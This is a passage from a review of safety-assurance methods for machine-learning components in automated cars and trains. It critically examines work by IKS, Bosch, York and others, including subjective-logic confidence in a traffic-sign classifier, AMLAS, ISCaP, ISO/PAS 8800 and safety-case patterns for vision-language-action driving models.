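In *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (2024), Herd and Burton, both then at IKS, asked how much confidence a good result on a proper test set deserves. Their example is a motorway driving function that has to hand control back to the driver at roadworks, so it must not miss construction signs. They trained a ResNet-18, a neural network with 18 layers, on a public collection of German traffic signs. The network recognised 470 of the 480 images of construction signs in the test set, so its recall, the share of actual signs that it found, was 98%. Herd and Burton consider this good but "certainly not sufficient" for safety.

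They expressed the result in subjective logic, a form of reasoning that keeps a lack of evidence separate from evidence against a claim. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes, s failures and a constant W, here 2, the formulas are:

- belief = r / (r + s + W) = 470/482 ≈ 0.975
- disbelief = s / (r + s + W) = 10/482 ≈ 0.021
- uncertainty = W / (r + s + W) = 2/482 ≈ 0.004

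With no test images, uncertainty would be 2/2 = 1. With 47 successes and one failure, recall would be nearly the same as with 480 images, but uncertainty would be 2/50 = 0.04, about ten times as high.

Each opinion corresponds to a probability distribution over the true recall. Herd and Burton report a 95% interval from 0.956 to 0.991 and suggest that a cautious engineer should assume 95.6% instead of 98%. However, those limits fit a 99% interval, and the 95% interval for the same distribution is about 0.962 to 0.989. The calculation also treats the 480 images as independent trials. If many of them show the same few signs, they provide less evidence than 480 independent images would.

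Herd and Burton then used trust discounting to reduce their trust in the recall according to how well the network's confidence scores matched its results. Trust discounting multiplies both belief and disbelief in the recall by the belief that the scores are well calibrated, and adds the amount removed to the uncertainty. The lower limit of the interval fell to 0.94.

The paper gives the calibration opinion an uncertainty of 0.0002, but its own formula yields 2/482, or about 0.004. Correcting this error raises the uncertainty of the combined opinion from 0.01 to about 0.013, but the lower limit of a 95% interval is still close to 0.94. It is also unclear why calibration should count against recall, since the network recognised the same 470 images however confident it was.

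In the last step, Herd and Burton measure data coverage by the combinations of conditions a dataset contains. Their sample ODD lists properties such as time of day, fog, rain and the state of the road. With four times of day and five road states there are 20 pairs, so a dataset that contains 18 of them covers 90%. Counting pairs keeps the task manageable, because the ten three-valued conditions that produced 59,049 full combinations have only 405 pairs. However, a dataset can contain every pair and still lack a dangerous combination of three conditions, such as night, rain and a broken road surface.

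Herd and Burton did not measure the coverage of the traffic-sign images. They assumed various values and calculated how the interval would change:

| Assumed data coverage | Lower limit of the recall |
|---|---|
| 99.9% or more | 0.94 |
| 99% | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.70 |

The upper limit stays at 0.99 or 1.00 throughout, so poor coverage produces a wide interval. The drop to 0.70 comes from the discounting rule, not from observed failures. At 90% coverage, the rule produces an opinion as uncertain as one based on fewer than 20 images. That may be too pessimistic if the missing combinations are rare and harmless, or too optimistic if they are common and the network fails in all of them.

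Herd and Burton acknowledge that their distributions describe "subjective trust" and that further empirical work must establish how well they capture the actual statistical uncertainty. Researchers could test this by leaving known conditions out of many test sets and counting how often the true recall falls within the calculated interval. Until then, 0.94 is a reason for caution but not a reliable lower limit.

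### The effort of quantifying a whole argument

The traffic-sign example combines three measurements under a single claim, while a real assurance case has hundreds of claims and pieces of evidence. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and found no empirical evidence that the methods would scale. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026), Diemert and Weber quote this criticism and try to estimate the work involved.

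Diemert and Weber, who developed Certus, modelled an argument with about 350 elements, similar in size to six published ones, and counted the decisions a user would have to make. They estimated that making them would take 13 hours with Certus, 14 hours with a method based on Bayesian networks and 26 hours with one based on Dempster-Shafer theory, a relative of subjective logic. The estimates assume that software supplies sensible default settings for four out of five steps, and that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes and each setting in the argument takes 30 seconds. They chose the two times by intuition.

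They did not test subjective logic, so the hours do not apply directly to the IKS method. Even 26 hours would be a small part of the work of developing an automated car. If the estimates are roughly right, the effort these methods take is a weaker objection than the lack of proof that the resulting numbers are accurate. A precise figure for the top claim could also give reviewers false confidence if it depends on hundreds of subjective judgements lower in the argument.

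### Planning and reinforcement learning

IKS has published far less on assurance arguments for the software that decides what a vehicle does next. The institute describes safe reinforcement learning as a focus of its research. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. The clearest link between this research and assurance cases is a small experiment in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (2023), by Eilers, Burton and two colleagues, all at IKS.

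Eilers and colleagues trained several agents to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid without hitting obstacles, then added a kind of obstacle that the agents had never encountered. A monitor compared the agents' choices, treating the situation as familiar if they all chose the same move and raising an alarm if their choices were spread over several moves. However, agents may also disagree because two routes are equally good. The researchers therefore replaced the unknown obstacle with a known one, measured the disagreement again and subtracted it from the first measurement. The remaining disagreement should be due to the unfamiliar obstacle.

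| Set-up | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 4.2% | none |
| Basic monitor | 0.39% | 11.5% |
| Monitor with subtraction | 0.25% | 11.2% |

Eilers and colleagues used these results in a GSN argument that the risk of collision is sufficiently low. Only the improved monitor meets the target of fewer than 0.3% missed hazards, but they chose that target as an illustration. They also assumed that the agent always avoids the obstacle once the monitor warns it. The subtraction is the hardest part to transfer to a road, because the software must identify the unfamiliar object and choose a familiar one to replace it. Eilers and colleagues leave choosing a suitable comparison scene to future work and say that the method still needs testing in realistic applications.

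### From test results to the road

None of these studies measured how safe a car is on the road. The tyre-noise team drove on public roads but published no failure rate, and the other experiments used stored images or a simulated grid. Even an exact measurement of recall would not be enough to calculate the risk. The sign classifier missed one image in 48, but a car approaching roadworks records many images of the same sign. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing five images in a row would be 1 in 48⁵, or about one in 250 million. If they had a common cause, such as mud on the sign, the car could miss all five as often as it misses one. The danger also depends on whether a map shows the roadworks or another sensor detects them, and on whether the driver is watching the road.

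## How safety engineers have used, changed and criticised the work

Other researchers often cite the papers from Bosch, IKS and York. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), for example, lists several of Burton's among the studies it selected. Such citations show that the papers are known, but not that anyone has used them to assess a vehicle. Projects that adopt a specific part of the work are better evidence of influence, although that part may still turn out to be wrong.

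### From lists of concerns to the crash rate

An early response came from Bosch, where Burton still worked. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) describe his team's GSN arguments and safety contracts as earlier steps towards arguing that a learned component is safe. They found that most work stayed at a high level, and set out nine technical concerns. Four are about data: the dataset may not match real driving conditions, those conditions may change after training, test images may be too similar to training images, and labels may be wrong. Three are about the network: people cannot follow its decisions, its confidence scores may be unreliable, and a small change in the input can change its output. The other two are rare critical situations and performance measures that ignore safety.

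If testers add extra scenes of rare, dangerous situations to a test set, the results no longer carry over to normal driving, because the test images no longer have the same distribution as the images the car will meet. A separate test set avoids this problem, but engineers can hardly know in advance which scenes will be difficult for a network that responds to pixel patterns instead of meaning. Willers and colleagues also criticise common performance measures. In their example of a car travelling at 30 km/h, these measures count missing a pedestrian 500 metres away the same as missing one directly in front of the car.

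In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues at the University of Waterloo and the Japanese supplier DENSO examined the connection between such misses and accidents. They too call Burton's GSN argument high-level. Their main complaint about the field is that it states safety claims for a car in terms of crashes but claims for a component in terms of errors per image. They quote sample claims from another team's template that a car will have at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector will identify traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. The template does not show how the second figure affects the first.

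Their own template, ISCaP, works down from the crash rate:

1. The top claim limits the probability of a crash caused by the perception component, assuming that the rest of the car works as designed.
2. Engineers list hazardous patterns, each of which combines a driving scenario with a sequence of errors that would cause a crash in it. One example is a car that waits to turn left and fails to detect an oncoming vehicle over several frames.
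3. For each pattern, they limit how often the scenario arises, how often the errors occur in it and how often a crash follows.
4. They divide the error rate further, by conditions that affect only perception and then into errors in single frames, which developers can measure in ordinary tests.

If a car makes such a left turn once every 100 hours, the detector produces the dangerous sequence in one turn out of 10,000, and half of those cases end in a crash, this pattern alone would cause one crash every 2 million hours. That is five times the rate of one hazardous event every 10 million hours that Burton and McDermid cite from EU regulation.

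Every step in ISCaP above the tests is a deduction, so engineers make Burton's inductive "leap of faith" only when they generalise from test results. However, they also need evidence that their list of patterns covers all the hazardous errors. The semantic gap is a problem again here, because a scenario nobody thought of has no pattern and is left out of the calculated crash rate.

### The driverless train

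Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) applied the ideas to railways in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*. Most of them worked at Siemens or the Technical University of Munich, but one worked at IKS, so the work was not fully independent. *Mind the Gaps* supplied their definition of the semantic gap, and the KI-Absicherung chapter supplied the idea that analysing specific insufficiencies produces evidence for an assurance case. Existing lists of concerns, including the one from Bosch, did not show how to get from a concern to a convincing case. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore broke each concern down into goals and wrote requirements that a reviewer can mark as met or not met.

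They tried this on a component that marks which pixels of a camera image show the railway track. To measure the effect of wrong labels, developers would train one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on altered ones, then test both on the same accurately labelled images. The difference in their scores must stay below a threshold. For synthetic images, developers would compare the network's scores on real and synthetic scenes. They would also compare its internal activations, in case it processes the two kinds of scene differently. The team excluded deliberate attacks on the network because the project's risk analysis had judged them extremely unlikely.

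The paper gives every threshold as a letter rather than a number and reports no measurements. It shows how to write the requirements but does not show that the track detector meets them. Schnitzer and colleagues also point out that addressing every concern on the list does not give an estimate of the probability of harm.

The list nevertheless guides the safety argument of safe.trAIn, the research project on a driverless regional train from which the example came, according to Thomas and Conrad (2025) in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*. They also cite Burton and Herd on managing uncertainty, but as one available approach rather than one the project applied.

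safe.trAIn has also put a number on what Burton's papers usually leave as a letter. It considers a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate target. Thomas and Conrad show how much such a number depends on the comparison behind it. If one simply assumes that a train driver makes an error once in 1,000 hours, the target for the machine becomes demanding. Yet recent studies suggest that drivers can avoid only about 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility.

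### York's method: the same claims in a different order

In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues at York published a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version. AMLAS follows the development of a learned component through six stages: defining its role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, engineers produce specified documents and test results and insert them into a ready-made GSN pattern. The completed patterns form the safety case.

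Stages 2 to 6 of AMLAS match IKS's claims G2 to G6 quite closely, but the two approaches focus engineers on different things. Suppose a detector often misses cyclists. In AMLAS, the team finds the failure during verification and goes back to revise the requirements and collect more data. With Burton's causal model, engineers consider what insufficiency the cyclists expose, what caused it, and whether downstream software could compensate for the error. A project manager gets a clearer list of next steps from AMLAS, but the causal model gives reviewers more reason to ask whether a finished task dealt with the actual problem.

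Paterson and colleagues write that Burton and Herd, among others, give no guidance on how to link development and assurance work to the structure of the argument. Schnitzer and colleagues criticise AMLAS as generic because it does not start from the known shortcomings of AI. A team could work through the AMLAS stages and use the causal model to decide what evidence each stage needs.

AMLAS has the better record of published use. Researchers have applied it to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis and to automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. Hawkins, one of its developers, and colleagues applied it to a wildfire alarm. Paterson and colleagues describe the braking study as independent. A tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, now in clinical trials and clinical use, turned out to have hazards that its designers had not identified. For example, it correctly classified a sample as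 cancerous but marked too little of the tissue. The team then had to revisit its original hazard analysis. Burton and Herd also expect this kind of correction after release.

These examples show that people can carry out the method, but they don't show that the resulting systems are safer. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to set precise measures for safety requirements, how to justify the criteria for data, and how to keep the evidence valid during use. According to the Lloyd's Register Foundation, York has since combined AMLAS and two of its other frameworks into the BIG Argument, a broader template for AI safety cases.

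### ISO/PAS 8800 and a battery

This research may reach car makers most directly through ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles. It covers risks from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI elements, and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Engineers use it for the trained model and the AI system around it, but still apply ISO 26262 to the vehicle function as a whole and to conventional software, including any inside the AI system.

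Under the specification, work on the assurance argument continues throughout the system's life. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a practice they consider widespread in the car industry, where engineers finish the design and tests first and assemble the argument just before release. Engineers who write the argument that late tend to build it around whatever evidence already exists. If they draft the claims first, they can notice missing evidence, such as recordings of wheelchair users, while there is still time to collect it.

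Burton led the development of ISO/PAS 8800, and a profile on AcademicJobs names him as convenor of the responsible ISO working group. This is good evidence of his personal influence, but it does not show which parts of the specification came from research at IKS. Paterson and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800 among the guidance that AMLAS has supported. The people involved have worked together for years, so it would be hard to credit any one institution with a particular idea.

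In an early application, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE examined a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery (*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, 2025). If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. The design therefore includes a simple conventional monitor that checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. The team applied ISO 26262 to the monitor and ISO/PAS 8800 to the network.

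They then simulated faults in the network's inputs. In each run they fixed one bit of the voltage, current or temperature value at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle, and compared the estimates with those from the correct data. Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimates and temperature faults the smallest, even though fixing bits at 0 changed the temperature data more than the other inputs. An engineer judging only by the size of the input error would therefore have misidentified the most critical sensor.

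The study shows how to divide a system between the two standards, but it contains only one kind of test and no complete assurance case. Testing the monitor itself remains future work. A battery is also an easier subject than city traffic because engineers can state the temperature and voltage limits at which a monitor should step in. Burton and McDermid doubted that engineers could set such limits for traffic.

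### Too little evidence, and too little doubt

Some critics accept assurance cases but question what engineers can base them on. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), from the consultancy Adelard and City, University of London, studied an experimental self-driving vehicle in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*. They argued that engineers could not base the assurance case on compliance with standards, because no validated standards existed for the technology, and that road trials alone were unlikely to be enough.

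They were just as sceptical of proofs that small changes to one image will not alter the network's output. Researchers choose arbitrarily how small the changes must be, nobody can list all the images a car will meet, and the usual mathematical distance between images poorly reflects how different they look to a person. An attacker could also cover a stop sign instead of making small changes to the image. Methods that verify more general behaviour need a precise specification, which perception lacks.

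Burton's answer, in effect, is to combine several kinds of evidence so that none has to support the whole claim. This works if they have different weaknesses. If the test set, the proof and the monitor all depend on the same incomplete description of the road, they can all miss the same condition, and together they then support the claim little better than one of them would alone.

Bloomfield and colleagues also found ordinary programming errors in YOLO, a widely used open-source program for detecting objects. One type of error could load incorrect but plausible values into the network. Burton's causal model leaves such bugs to established standards, which is reasonable only if developers apply those standards to downloaded code. Bloomfield and colleagues also called for shared data on algorithms, training and incidents, which is harder to meet. ISO/PAS 8800 has since filled part of the gap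 in standards, but it is a specification and does not supply test results.

Another objection is that drawing a diagram of claims and evidence encourages engineers to look for evidence that confirms the claims. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby responded with Assurance 2.0, which adds "defeaters", or explicit reasons why a claim might be false. For a claim that a detector finds 98% of pedestrians, a defeater might be that the test and training images come from the same streets. The team has to refute it or record it as a remaining risk.

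In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues from the University of Warwick and the British company Wayve applied this approach to cars controlled by a single end-to-end AI system. They note that GSN shows how an argument is organised but gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough, and that teams sometimes use it to document decisions they have already made. Their framework divides the case into requirements, testing and operation, then divides each phase into steps. For every step, engineers examine six factors borrowed from manufacturing: people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment.

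Burton and Herd already ask reviewers to challenge the context, evidence and inferences in a diagram, so their approach differs from Assurance 2.0 less than it first appears. Assurance 2.0 records the doubts in the argument itself, so a later reader can check how they were handled. The six factors help a team remember who labelled the images and with what tools, but they don't help it identify which unusual road users are missing. Whether Chen and colleagues' aim of a "complete" set of arguments is realistic therefore depends on how well the team knows the road.

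### Cars without a separate pedestrian detector

End-to-end systems pose a more basic problem for the IKS arguments. In most of the work from Bosch and IKS, one component detects pedestrians or signs and other software decides how to drive. Testers can compare the detections with labels and count the misses. An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into driving actions, so it need not produce a list of pedestrians for testers to check. Vision-language-action models also accept spoken or written instructions and explain their actions in words.

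In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues from York University in Toronto and Japan's National Institute of Informatics argue that existing methods for driving systems, including AMLAS, do not cover the hazards created by instructions given to the car. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. They extended the usual hazard analysis to include safe instructions as well as dangerous ones. They also designed two GSN patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for carrying out safe ones, and applied them to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in the CARLA simulator. The patterns cover manoeuvres such as overtaking, reversing and crossing an intersection.

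The safety contract could still apply after this change. Its formula does not require the output to be a list of objects, so engineers could treat the steering and braking commands as the output and a safe distance from people as the guarantee. But the contract would be much harder to test. An image of a pedestrian has a fairly clear correct label, while many different steering and braking commands may be acceptable in the same scene, and whether one was safe may only become clear seconds later. Engineers would need driving tests or simulations instead of a labelled image set. ISCaP has the same difficulty because it also assumes a separate perception component. Paterson and colleagues state that AMLAS mainly concerns traditional learned components, not large language models.

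Yu and colleagues have not solved the older problem either. One of several goals in their safety case is that SimLingo can "process information properly" from its camera, and most of the IKS research concerns how to support such a claim. Their study is also an initial proposal that covers a single model in simulation, with further case studies still to come.

### A reassessment from York

Burton has revisited the argument since moving to York. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) conclude that assurance for autonomous AI systems still falls short of that for conventional safety-critical systems. They do not expect one new technique to close this gap, and recommend combining several extensions to current practice, in particular building causal models of the system and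 its environment.

A list of operating conditions might contain "low sun" and "wet road" as separate entries. A causal model would record that both can produce glare, which reduces contrast and so makes a pedestrian harder to detect. Engineers could then see that the combination needs its own test, and look for sources of glare that the list omits. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti et al., 2026) develops this idea and proposes a format that software can check. The format combines fixed rules, probabilities and causal links, so that engineers can trace a hazard back to its conditions and refine the safety requirements to match.

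This proposal for the completeness of requirements is more specific than Burton and Herd's list of known triggering conditions. It also moves some of the difficulty into the model, because people still have to decide which causes to include. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti accept that some uncertainty about the argument will always remain in complex environments. They therefore call for repeated review that shows how strong or weak each safety claim is.

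### Current work at IKS

IKS is now pursuing a more formal version of the contract approach in Safe AI Engineering, a German industry project that follows KI-Absicherung. The project runs from March 2025 to February 2028, with 24 partners and a budget of €34.5 million. The partners include Bosch, Mercedes-Benz and Porsche, and two organisations closer to vehicle approval, the Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute and TÜV AI.Lab. The partners plan to develop their method on a pedestrian detector, in three use cases of increasing complexity, and hope it will become a basis for regulatory approval.

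According to its project page, *Safe AI Engineering*, Fraunhofer IKS co-leads the work on the formal basis of the safety argument. Its researchers derive requirements and acceptance criteria from the standards and write the requirements as contracts. They aim to calculate how far the system fulfils them and how much confidence the argument deserves. Like Herd and Burton in their work on traffic signs, they will face the question of whether the calculated confidence matches what happens on the road.

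For assurance after the first release, IKS offers a platform called APIKS. It connects a modular driving system to simulators such as CARLA, so that developers can test a changed perception function in a virtual car before they install it in a real one. IKS says this supports continuous monitoring and safety claims under realistic conditions, but its page on the platform gives no results from its use. Developers can use a simulator to check quickly whether an update has made the car perform worse in a known situation, but they still need observations from real roads to learn about situations that nobody has programmed into the simulator.
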